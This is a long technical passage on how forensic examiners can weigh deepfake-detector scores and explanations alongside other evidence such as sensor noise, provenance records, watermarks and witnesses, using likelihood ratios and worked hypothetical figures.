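An explanation has to add something to the prediction it accompanies. *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of the prediction alone in two online studies with 15,016 participants. People and the leading detection model of the time were about equally accurate on a mixture of authentic videos and deepfakes, but they made different mistakes. People who could see the model's prediction were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate.

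The gain was possible because the participants and the detector made different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. But the participants could not reliably tell which of the detector's predictions to ignore. Ideally, an explanation would help them do that.

*Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) analyses the same detection task to estimate how much useful information about the videos people and the model failed to use. The model generally used more of this information than people did, but people who saw its predictions still did not use everything that it had. For example, the predictions did not significantly improve their use of information about whether someone in the video had dark skin. The paper suggests that explanations might help people use such information, but it did not test any.

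### The wider evidence on people and AI

Researchers have run many more experiments outside deepfake detection. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average performances divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Adding explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

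What mattered was who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks shows the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
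| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, an examiner could gain more from a detector on phone footage, where people tend to be better, than on still faces. People in the University of Florida's tests did no better than chance on still faces, and someone who is guessing has no sound basis for overriding an accurate detector.

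Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was similar. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people alone. That is weak evidence of better reliance, because people who follow a strong AI more often will also do better than they would alone. The studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways, and the researchers treat this part of the analysis as exploratory.

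Extra information about an AI's advice can make people follow it more often without helping them judge whether it is right. In a controlled experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two conclusions agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right, but people who saw it followed the AI more often. Seeing a disagreement did not change their decisions.

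Written explanations separately raised accuracy, also by making people follow an AI that was usually right. A deepfake tool that gives separate scores for picture and sound could mislead an examiner in the same way, because two high scores look like confirmation. The examiner needs to know how often both scores are high for genuine clips.

Showing examples can involve a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one than people who saw which features had influenced the AI. But they were less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong than people who had no explanation. The size of both effects is uncertain, with estimates ranging from about 1% or less to 25% or more. A detector that displays similar known fakes beside the assault video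 might therefore help an examiner who had wrongly thought the video genuine, but mislead one who had rightly thought so.

### When the explanation makes the answer easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that these results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In one example, an AI has to decide whether any path leads from the entrance of a maze to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a route, the person can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall.

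Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by this standard. In 24 of them, the explanation described how the AI had reached its answer but did not let people verify it. People and AI together outperformed either alone in only three of these 24, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to achieve this without the explanation. In the other five results, the explanation allowed verification, and people and AI together outperformed either alone in all five. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so it does not test their theory independently.

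Fok and Weld also consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a decision about a single item. This view is right for a claim that the examiner can check, such as the impossible shadow in the assault video. It is less convincing when the examiner cannot verify the verdict and must rely on the detector's record. A faithful explanation might then show that the detector had responded to compression, a reason to doubt its score on a copied file. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people predict how well an AI will cope with new material.

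*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance. It reports five maze studies with 731 people and a simulated AI. With easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. With harder mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation than when they had only the AI's answer. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers made the explanation easier to follow, and when they paid more for correct answers.

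Vasconcelos and colleagues infer that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. In one, people could guess the calories in a pictured meal or check the AI's figures for each ingredient. Unsurprisingly, many skipped the check. Over-reliance may therefore depend partly on how a tool presents its reasons, which a developer can change.

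Another approach is to force people to think first. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used measures such as a compulsory wait before the explanation appeared. These measures made participants follow less wrong advice, but also less right advice. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, which is another reason not to choose a tool by users' ratings.

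Detector explanations differ in how well they suit this kind of checking. The impossible shadow suits it almost as well as the maze does, because an examiner can draw the lines in minutes. The blurred teeth are even easier to confirm but are weak evidence that the video is fake. Such an explanation may be especially risky, because confirming the blur feels like checking the verdict. Fok and Weld point out that even in the mazes, a highlighted route that crosses a wall does not prove that no other route exists. Similarly, a mistaken claim about a shadow does not prove that the video is genuine.

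Long written rationales make it harder to tell when a detector is right. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible explanations without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. A paragraph that mixes one testable claim about a shadow with five vague remarks about lighting takes longer to check. A tool that gave only the claim about the shadow, with the frame and the points to join, would make checking easier.

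### How few of the participants were examiners

No published experiment appears to have measured correct switches and correct refusals among forensic examiners using an explained deepfake detector. The shortage extends well beyond forensic work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through people's decisions. Twenty of these used lay people or crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, and seven used a simulated AI. About half of the 22 listed their participants or tasks as a limitation.

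Examiners may rely on detectors differently from lay people because they know more. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,200 people in the United States in which even short lessons and exercises improved the detection of deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points. An examiner with years of training may be much better than lay people to begin with, at least on some material, and would then be right more often when they disagree with the detector.

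In an image-matching experiment by Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025), visual explanations did not affect performance or confidence. People who knew more about AI did better at the task and relied on the explanations less often.

An examiner also has hours rather than seconds, can measure a shadow or a noise pattern, and may have to defend the result in court. The maze studies suggest that easier checking and higher stakes should reduce over-reliance. *AutoAnalysis* also found that crowdworkers tend to benefit less from AI than other participants, so experiments with crowdworkers may understate what professionals could gain.

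None of this guarantees that examiners will do better. An examiner who is used to being right may refuse correct advice about a new generator whose faults are no longer visible. Wrong advice was common in many of the experiments, at 25% of cases in the car study and about half in the hotel study, but an examiner with a good detector might see a wrong verdict only occasionally and get little practice at recognising one. Algorithms can also bias trained examiners in fingerprint and face comparison, so expertise is not a sufficient safeguard.

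A laboratory could measure this with its own staff, using clips of known origin and showing the explanation for a random half of them. It would need a large collection. If the detector is wrong about 10% of the clips and an examiner's first judgement is right for 80% of those, only 8 in every 100 clips would show whether the examiner rejects wrong advice. Getting 50 such cases would take 625 clips. The laboratory could include more of the detector's known errors, as Schemmer and colleagues did with the hotel reviews, but examiners who notice many mistakes may become more suspicious of it than they would be in casework.

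## Which evidence about a recording is independent of the detector?

People often cannot tell from an explanation when a detector is wrong, so an examiner needs other evidence that is unlikely to mislead in the same cases. Evidence is independent of the detector if, among fakes and among genuine recordings separately, it misleads no more often when the detector is wrong than when it is right. Statisticians call this conditional independence. They separate the two groups because any two good methods will usually agree, simply because both are right.

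Suppose two detectors learned from the same collection of fakes. Each labels 90% of the fakes from familiar generators "fake" but only 10% of those from a new generator, and half of all fakes come from the new one. Each detector therefore labels half of all fakes "genuine". If each also labels 95% of genuine recordings "genuine", that label is 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9 times as probable for a genuine recording as for a fake. If the two labels were independent, the ratio for both together would be 1.9 × 1.9 = 3.6. But the detectors mostly miss the same fakes, so 41% of all fakes get the label "genuine" from both, instead of the 25% expected from independent labels. The correct ratio is 0.90 / 0.41 = 2.2, even if the detectors' errors are otherwise unrelated, so the second detector adds very little to the 1.9 from the first.

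### How often detectors fail together

In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Junade Ali ran three openly available detectors on 2,000 photographs from Flickr and 2,000 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which is newer than all three detectors. Of the fakes, 86 escaped all three detectors, compared with about 58 if the detectors' errors had been unrelated. Of the photographs, 33 were wrongly flagged by at least two detectors, compared with about 19 for unrelated errors.

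The detectors' errors overlapped, but their agreement was still informative. At least two detectors flagged 69.5% of the fakes and 1.7% of the photographs, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 42. That ratio may be too high for casework, because the fakes had all passed through X, while the photographs were uploaded to Flickr in 2014 or earlier. The detectors could have picked up differences in file processing.

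Detectors with the same design behave more alike. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined five scores, three of which came from versions of one detector, AIDE, trained on different data. On average, a pair of scores gave different labels to 34% of the images. Two of the AIDE versions disagreed on only 14%, the lowest rate of any pair. All three AIDE versions failed on a single-pixel image because they prepare images in the same way. The one detector still running gave the image a score of 0.019, close to "genuine", but the combined system reported a 99.85% probability that it was AI-generated.

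Different training data can make a second detector more useful. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) describes two detectors with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.913, one trained only on real images. Averaging their scores raised the AUC to 0.94. An examiner with two high scores should therefore check what data each detector was trained on and whether the two share a design.

### The phone and the chain of custody

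The best evidence would be the phone that recorded the assault video. If the police found the original file on it, they could compare that file with their copy. A detector's difficulty with compressed footage or new generators wouldn't affect the comparison. The risk is that somebody copied a fake onto the phone, used it to film a screen, or staged the attack.

A chain of custody is the documented history of who held a file and what they did with it. It can rule out changes after the police received the file, but it usually starts after any forgery would have been made. In *Matter of M.S.*, as Police1 recounts, a hacker had reportedly saved the clips from home security cameras in 2019, and the FBI found them in 2022, so no police record could cover the years between.

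### Metadata and file structure

Metadata are details stored with a file, such as the time, place and phone model. File structure is how software arranged and compressed the contents. For example, a JPEG image contains a table of numbers that sets how strongly each level of detail is compressed, and different programs use different tables. A table that the claimed phone never uses suggests another program saved the file.

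Correct metadata are weak evidence that a recording is genuine. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that ordinary metadata carry no signature, so anyone can edit them. Odd metadata are also weak evidence that a recording is fake. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) sorted photographs from Apple's iPhone 17 Pro Max by resolution, lens, software version and metadata fields. They found 48 common combinations, 42 of which came from one user each. An examiner therefore cannot learn everything a phone can produce from a few sample files.

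A file's structure and a detector's score can also reflect the same cause. In the main test collection used by Singh and colleagues, every genuine face they checked had one compression table and every synthetic face had another. Software could have separated the two groups from the tables alone, and nobody knows how far the detectors' good results depended on compression. In the assault case, the file structure may show that a messaging app re-encoded the video. The same re-encoding could have blurred the teeth and raised the score to 0.91. If so, an examiner who cited both the re-encoding and the score as signs of forgery would be counting one cause twice.

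### Camera sensor noise

To link a picture to a phone by its sensor noise, an examiner first needs reference photographs from that phone. With the phone missing, they might come from the owner's online backup. Software smooths each photograph to get a clean version *D<sub>l</sub>* and subtracts this from the original, which leaves the noise *R<sub>l</sub>*. It then estimates the sensor's fingerprint, pixel by pixel:

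$$\hat{K} = \frac{\sum_l R_l D_l}{\sum_l D_l^2}$$

Random noise tends to cancel out in the sum, while the sensor's fixed pattern remains. The examiner then correlates the fingerprint, multiplied by the questioned image, with that image's own noise. The usual score divides the squared correlation *C* at the correct alignment by its average at all other alignments:

$$\mathrm{PCE} = \frac{C(0,0)^2}{\text{average of } C(x,y)^2 \text{ over other shifts}}$$

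A common threshold for declaring a match is 60, which is much too low for recent phones because phones of the same model add similar patterns when they process a picture. Loison and colleagues tested 30 phones from Google, Samsung and Apple. Keeping false matches between phones of the same model and software version down to 5% required thresholds between 213 and 2,652. At those thresholds, the method linked only 11% to 53% of images to the right phone. A match therefore had a likelihood ratio between about 2 and 11 for "this phone" against "another phone of the same model". A failed match was even weaker evidence, since about half or more of the images from the right phone also failed.

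Loison and colleagues then subtracted the average score that the same image got with the other phones of the same model and software version. This removed much of the shared pattern and raised the proportion of correct links to between 44% and 94%. The improved score isn't ready for casework, because it assumes that the true phone is among the candidates and was tested only on groups of up to six phones, using still photographs without digital zoom.

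Some camera settings also cause false matches. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) found that portrait mode adds a pattern so strong that every portrait photograph in the test scored well above the threshold, whether or not it came from the phone in question. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) traced false matches to patterns shared by several Galaxy models, and found that raw images, which are saved before most of the phone's processing, avoid them.

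Sensor noise is only partly independent of a detector, because some detectors also analyse faint noise, and heavy compression damages that noise for both the detector and the camera match. Even a reliable match shows only that the phone's camera took the picture. Someone could have photographed a fake on a screen, or replaced a face and left the noise in the rest of the frame intact.

### Signed provenance records

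The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard, best known as Content Credentials, for records that nobody should be able to edit unnoticed. A camera or program records a file's origin, any edits and any use of AI, adds a hash of the file's contents, and signs the record with a private key. To check the record, software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

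A valid record shows that a particular signer vouched for the file. Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition, stress that the record does not prove the content true. TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* adds that it does not rule out changes made before the first signature. According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a record that names a human author can be cryptographically valid even if an AI model made the picture.

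People have obtained false records from real cameras. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign a wholly AI-generated picture. After Nikon revoked the camera's certificate, one Adobe tool still accepted the signature, while another company's tool rejected it (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026). In August 2026, Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* presented an AI-generated image with a valid record from Google's Pixel camera app, which has the highest security rating C2PA currently awards.

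Genuine records have problems as well. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the trusted timestamp on one picture and the GPS location on another, and the checking software detected neither change. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of the system passed the check in January 2025, but the unchanged file failed a year later. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence yet. These are demonstrations, so they don't show how often an examiner would meet a false record.

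Checking a signature doesn't use the pixel patterns that a detector relies on, so the two methods share no technical weakness. But a forger who takes the trouble to obtain a false record will probably also choose a generator that detectors miss, and then the "genuine" label and the valid record would both be misleading. Young and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to be able to remove or undermine every method of this kind.

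### Watermarks

A watermark is a faint pattern that a developer adds to everything its generator produces and a matching decoder can find. Ali submitted 200 of the GPT-Image-2 images and 200 of the Flickr photographs to OpenAI's checking tool, which looks for the SynthID watermark. The tool found the watermark in 36 of the AI images and none of the photographs. With only 200 photographs, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 1.8%.

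The tool found the watermark in 36 images, all of which appeared on X on or after April 25, 2026, almost a month before OpenAI announced the watermark. These made up 65% of the 55 images from those last four days. An examiner who treats a missing watermark as evidence therefore has to know when the generator began adding one.

Editing can also remove a watermark. NDTV's *Meta AI Image Detector Fails To Identify Some Of Its Own Cropped* reports a Reuters test in which Meta's tool recognised all 40 images from the company's own generator. After Reuters cropped the images to between a third and a half of their size, the tool missed 55% of them.

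A detected watermark is strong evidence that an AI tool processed the file, but not that the scene is invented. Young and colleagues warn that someone could discredit a genuine photograph by making a trivial AI edit to it, since a simple checking tool might then report the whole picture as AI-generated. Watermark evidence is independent of the detector's score unless the detector has learned to respond to the watermark.

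### Other recordings, places and times

Suppose a neighbour's doorbell camera filmed the street on the night of the alleged assault. If it shows the same two people making the same movements as in the disputed recording, a forger would have had to fake both recordings consistently, or fake one to match the other. The examiner compares the movements, sounds and timing directly, so the detector's errors don't affect the comparison.

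The value of the second recording depends on its separate origin, since two phones holding the same clip are one source. Young and colleagues also expect generators to produce a scene from several camera angles, and forgers to build false histories around real events. It therefore matters whether the neighbour handed over the footage before anyone could have seen the phone video.

An earlier version of the disputed video could reveal even more, for example if it showed a different face. Investigators can search for one with a soft hash, a short code that survives small edits because software computes it from a coarse version of the picture. Unrelated pictures sometimes produce matching codes, so a person has to check each match.

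Place, time and weather checks compare the scene with outside facts. An examiner might visit the street, compare the shop signs with dated photographs, or look up whether it rained that night. Like the shadow tests, these checks do little to expose a face swap or a lip-sync fake. In *Matter of M.S.*, the police matched the room and several objects, but the majority reasoned that a real background doesn't prove the actions took place. One dissenting judge replied that no forger could have known about the objects that police found in a locked bedroom. The disagreement suggests that a matching detail carries more weight when fewer people could have known it.

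A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match, but it has two possible explanations. If the street is wet in the video and weather records show a dry night, the video may be fake, or it may be a genuine recording from another night.

### Witnesses

A witness who saw the event or operated the camera can say whether the video shows what happened. The witness's memory and honesty don't depend on the detector's training data, so this evidence starts out independent. It loses that independence if an investigator tells the witness whether the software found the video fake or genuine before asking about it.

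Testimony can be independent of the detector and still be weak evidence. A complainant who supplied the assault video would vouch for it whether it was genuine or they had forged it, so the likelihood ratio of that testimony is close to 1. Testimony from a bystander who has no stake in the case and describes the blow before seeing the video is much stronger evidence. Denials need to be weighed with the same care. In *Matter of M.S.*, the daughter denied the abuse, and two courts still found that it had happened before the highest court reversed them.

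### The examiner's own look

An examiner who watches the video before opening the detector's report provides partly independent evidence. People and detectors make different mistakes, but compression and good generators make it harder for both to tell real videos from fake ones.

An examiner who has read the detector's explanation that the teeth are blurred is no longer an independent observer, because they now know to look at the mouth and what to look for there. Even a genuine phone video would probably show this blur, and listing it beside the detector's score as a second reason would give the detector's opinion extra weight.

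A measurement, such as drawing the lines of a shadow, is less affected by this. But the examiner is testing that shadow because the explanation mentioned it, so they should measure the others too.

### Why missing traces prove little

Fakes often contain no visible artefacts, and genuine recordings often have no provenance record. The weight of a missing trace as evidence depends on how often fakes lack it compared with genuine recordings. In Ali's sample, the tool found no watermark in 82% of the AI images and 100% of the photographs. The likelihood ratio for "fake" relative to "genuine" is therefore 0.82, which is very slight support for "genuine". It would be even closer to 1 if the sample included fakes from generators that add no watermark.

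A lack of artefacts is weak evidence that a video is genuine, because a competent forger's video would also look clean. Gazis and colleagues explain that the last stage of making a deepfake usually includes blending, colour matching and re-encoding, which hide the obvious traces.

A missing provenance record is even less informative. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove these records. Suppose that 5% of genuine phone videos and 1% of fakes reach the police with a camera's record attached. The presence of a record would then favour "genuine" by a ratio of 5, but its absence would favour "fake" by a ratio of only 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.04.

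A missing trace matters when the examiner has good reason to expect it. For example, someone may present a file as an untouched original from a camera that signs everything. If 95% of such originals but only 5% of fakes have a valid record, the lack of one is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely for a fake as for an original.

Several missing traces can also have a single cause. Sending a video through a messaging app could remove its metadata and provenance record, weaken a watermark and damage the sensor noise. In that case, an examiner who lists all four as grounds for suspicion has evidence only that someone sent the video through an app.

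The table grades the evidence about a copied phone video like the one in the assault case. The grades are judgements because few of these sources have measured error rates.

| Evidence | Independence from the detector | Strength for "genuine" | Strength for "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second detector, similar design or training data | Low | Weak | Weak |
| Second detector, different design and training data | Medium | Weak if the generator may be new | Moderate |
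| Original file on the source phone, with documented handling | High | Strong | Strong if the original differs from the copy; weak if the phone is missing |
| Metadata and file structure | Medium | Weak | Moderate if they contradict the claimed source; weak if missing |
| Sensor noise | Medium | Moderate if tested on that phone model | Weak |
| Signed provenance record | High, except against a skilled forger | Moderate | Strong if a trusted generator signed it; weak if missing |
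| Watermark | High, unless the detector responds to it | Weak if missing | Strong for use of AI, weaker for an invented scene |
| Another recording with a separate origin | High | Strong | Strong if the two conflict |
| Place, time and weather | High | Weak, unless few people knew the details | Moderate, since the date may be wrong |
| Witness with no stake, questioned before hearing the verdict | High | Moderate to strong | Moderate |
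| Witness who supplied the video | High | Weak | Strong if the witness admits forging it |
| Examiner's look before the explanation | Medium | Weak | Moderate |
| Examiner's look after the explanation | Low | Weak | Weak, unless a measurement confirms it |

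## How much should the explanation count once the other evidence is in?

To combine the detector's result with evidence from the phone, the witnesses and any other recordings, an examiner has to give each a weight. The explanation is hard to weigh because it comes from the same tool and the same pixels as the score. An examiner may count the same evidence twice by treating the explanation as a separate finding, or lose a useful check by ignoring it. The examiner can avoid both problems by counting the score first and then assessing what the explanation adds, given that score.

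### Splitting the likelihood ratio

Let *S* be the score and *E* the explanation. The probability that a fake produces both is the probability that it gets the score, multiplied by the probability that a fake with that score also gets the explanation:

$$P(S, E \mid \text{fake}) = P(S \mid \text{fake}) \times P(E \mid S, \text{fake})$$

The same holds for genuine recordings. Dividing the first equation by the second gives the likelihood ratio for the two together:

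$$\frac{P(S,E \mid \text{fake})}{P(S,E \mid \text{genuine})} = \frac{P(S \mid \text{fake})}{P(S \mid \text{genuine})} \times \frac{P(E \mid S, \text{fake})}{P(E \mid S, \text{genuine})}$$

or, in short, LR(score and explanation) = LR(score) × LR(explanation given score). This is exact and does not require the score and the explanation to be independent. If the score is simply the label "fake", the last factor compares how often the explanation accompanies the detector's correct alarms with how often it accompanies its false ones. For a tool that writes the same paragraph after every alarm, this factor is 1.

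*E* can also stand for the result of a check. "The examiner drew the lines and found the shadow impossible" can have a much higher ratio than "the tool reported an impossible shadow".

### The assault video in numbers

All the figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that one in ten of the recordings disputed in cases like the assault trial is fake, so the prior odds that a recording is fake are 1 to 9. The laboratory has retested its detector on phone clips sent through a messaging app, and the detector now flags 70% of the fakes and 8% of the genuine clips. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.08 = 8.75. It raises the odds that the recording is fake to 8.75 to 9, a probability of 49%.

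The table follows 10,000 such recordings, of which 1,000 are fake. Each row counts the recordings that match all the findings listed in it.

| Findings | Ratio of the last finding | Fake | Genuine | Probability of a fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Flag | 0.70 / 0.08 = 8.75 | 700 | 720 | 49% |
| Flag, general paragraph about lighting | 0.95 / 0.90 = 1.06 | 665 | 648 | 51% |
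| Flag, shadow confirmed as impossible | 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 | 420 | 36 | 92% |
| Flag, shadow found to be correct | 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42 | 280 | 684 | 29% |
| Flag, impossible shadow, original found on the phone | 0.01 / 0.50 = 1/50 | 4.2 | 18 | 19% |

The general paragraph accompanies 95% of the correct alarms and 90% of the false ones, so reading it should barely change the examiner's mind. The claim about the shadow is more useful because the examiner can test it. If the examiner confirms it in 60% of the correct alarms but only 5% of the false ones, a successful check raises the probability that the alarm is correct from 49% to 92%.

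A failed check lowers the probability of a fake to 29%, well above the original 10%. The flag still counts as some evidence because 40% of correct flags also fail this check. Some of those would be face swaps, which leave the real shadows in place.

In the last row, the police find the missing phone, and the file on it matches their copy. Suppose this would happen with half of the genuine recordings but only 1% of the fakes, whatever the detector and the shadow check had shown. The probability that the video is fake then falls to 19%. Without the shadow check it would have been 2%, so the check still matters, even though the phone outweighs it. An examiner who has both the shadow result and the phone match should also look for a second street lamp, which could cast an unexpected shadow in a genuine video.

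### Counting the same evidence twice

If the examiner treated the flag and the general paragraph as two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 8.75, their combined ratio would seem to be 77, and the probability would come out at 89% instead of 51%. A tool that adds a heat map and a list of artefacts gives the examiner more chances to make this mistake. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, warns that treating related observations as independent risks this kind of double counting. It also says that investigators and juries may be unable to spot the problem without a suitable expert.

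*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* notes that Scots law requires evidence from a second, independent source for the crucial facts in a criminal case. An explanation computed from the same pixels as the score would be a poor candidate for that second source.

An examiner can also double count evidence after checking the explanation. Suppose the tool cites blurred teeth, and the laboratory finds this blur in 50% of all fakes and 4% of all genuine clips, which suggests a ratio of 12.5. But blur may be what triggers the false alarms. If it appears in 60% of the flagged fakes and 30% of the flagged genuine clips, its ratio after a flag is only 2, and the probability that the clip is fake rises from 49% to 66% instead of 92%. The laboratory therefore has to measure how often the artefact appears in clips the detector has flagged. Rates from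 a general study of artefacts will usually give too high a ratio.

A faithful explanation may add less evidence than an unfaithful one. If blur drove the detector's score, the score already contains much of the evidence from the blur. An impossible shadow that the detector ignored may add more, although an explanation that cites the shadow as a reason for the score is unfaithful. Faithfulness helps the examiner recognise the overlap between the explanation and the score, but it does not increase the weight of the explanation.

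The same rule applies to every later finding. The examiner should calculate the phone's ratio given the flag and the shadow check. If evidence is independent of the detector, its ratio stays the same whether or not the detector has flagged the recording, so the examiner can simply multiply by it.

### Do the investigator and the detector make separate mistakes?

The test of public tools by Rettinger and colleagues offers a rare chance to examine this kind of independence. A verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of 14.2 when the investigator judged by eye and 8.4 when it came from the detector FaceOnLive. If their errors were independent among fakes and among genuine images, two verdicts of "fake" would have a combined ratio of 14.2 × 8.4, or about 119.

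Rettinger and colleagues report that when the investigator and FaceOnLive agreed, they were right 97% of the time, or odds of about 32 to 1. But there were 90 fakes and 60 genuine images, so the odds that an image was fake were 1.5 to 1 before anyone examined it. If agreement on "fake" was right as often as agreement on "genuine", dividing the first odds by the second gives agreement on "fake" a likelihood ratio of about 22. This is less than a fifth of the ratio from multiplication.

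The difference suggests that the errors overlapped, but it depends on only three images. The published percentages imply that the investigator and FaceOnLive agreed on 115 images and were both wrong on three of them. The percentages do not show how many of those three were genuine images that both called fake. The ratio for agreement on "fake" would be 40 if one was, about 20 if two were, and about 13 if all three were. If none were, the test could not give a finite ratio.

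Independent errors would have produced 1.8 joint mistakes on average, and three or more about one time in four. The counts are therefore far too small either to prove that the errors are dependent or to support a ratio of 119.

Another reason to expect overlap is that a fake from a good generator can fool both the investigator and the detector. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four multimodal language models on 200 authentic evidence images and 1,200 synthetic ones from six generators. Whether people or models could spot a fake depended largely on which generator had made it.

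Rettinger and colleagues suggest treating agreement between an investigator and a detector as a strong sign that both are right. To measure how strong, a laboratory should count how often its own examiners and detector agree on clips of known origin, with separate counts for "fake" and "genuine". Until it has recorded enough clips that both got wrong, reporting only the stronger of the examiner's and detector's likelihood ratios would be safer than reporting their product.

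### Low base rates and the reversed probability

Given the same evidence and the same detector error rates, the probability that a recording is fake depends heavily on how common fakes are. If only 1% of the 10,000 recordings were fake, the detector would flag 70 fakes and 792 genuine recordings, so a flagged recording would have an 8% chance of being fake. Even a confirmed impossible shadow would raise that chance only to about 51%. If half the recordings were fake, the flag alone would mean a 90% chance.

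The 97% from the test of public tools also depends on the share of fakes among the test images, which was 60%. If only one image in ten were fake, a likelihood ratio of 22 would make agreement on "fake" right only 71% of the time. A court can't apply a test's percentage of correct answers to its own exhibits unless fakes are about as common among them as among the test images.

A related mistake is to confuse the probability of the finding if the recording is fake with the probability that the recording is fake given the finding. Lawyers call this the prosecutor's fallacy, or transposing the conditional. In the example, the detector flags 8% of genuine recordings, but a flagged recording has a 51% chance of being genuine, because there are nine genuine recordings for every fake. In the assault trial, a jury that took that chance to be 8% might disregard a genuine recording, which would help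 the defence.

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes applying the prior odds as a task for the judge or jury. The Forensic Science Regulator offers experts standard wording to make this clear. The wording explains that the expert has assessed how much more probable the observations would be under one proposition than the other, and that this does not mean the first proposition is more likely to be true. An examiner who reported "a 92% chance that the video is fake" would have assumed prior odds that depend on evidence outside the laboratory.

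### What an explanation is worth to a decision

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports one side. It does not show whether the finding would change what anyone does. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure that by the improvement an explanation could bring to a decision. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff from taking action *a* when the truth is *s*, the value of a finding *v* is

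$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_v\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid v]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

The first term is the average payoff for someone who sees the finding and then chooses the best action. The second is the payoff from the best single action without it.

If a correct classification in the invented case scores 1 and a wrong one 0, calling all 10,000 recordings genuine scores 9,000. The flag alone doesn't improve that score, because a flagged recording is still slightly more likely to be genuine than fake. Adding the general paragraph makes "fake" the better answer for a group of 665 fakes and 648 genuine recordings, a gain of 17. The shadow check does the same for a group of 420 fakes and 36 genuine recordings, a gain of 384.

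The result also depends on the cost of each mistake. As *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* explains, the ratio has to exceed a threshold set by the prior odds and the costs:

$$LR > \frac{P(\text{genuine})}{P(\text{fake})} \times \frac{\text{cost of rejecting a genuine recording}}{\text{cost of accepting a fake}}$$

If rejecting a genuine recording is as bad as accepting a fake, the threshold is 9. The flag's ratio of 8.75 falls just short, and adding the explanatory paragraph raises it just above. If rejecting a genuine recording were five times as bad, the threshold would be 45. The paragraph would then not change the decision, but the flag and the confirmed shadow together would still be enough, with a combined ratio of 8.75 × 12 = 105.

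Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the item and the detector's prediction gains nothing from an explanation. The explanation is computed from those two things, so the ideal reasoner could have computed it too. By the same argument, someone who could extract all the evidence from the video would not need the detector either.

This is consistent with the ratio of 12 for the shadow, which applies to an examiner who has counted the flag but has not yet examined the shadow. The explanation helps by leading the examiner to evidence that was already in the video. If the examiner had already drawn the lines, the tool's remark about the shadow would add nothing, and counting it would count the same evidence twice.

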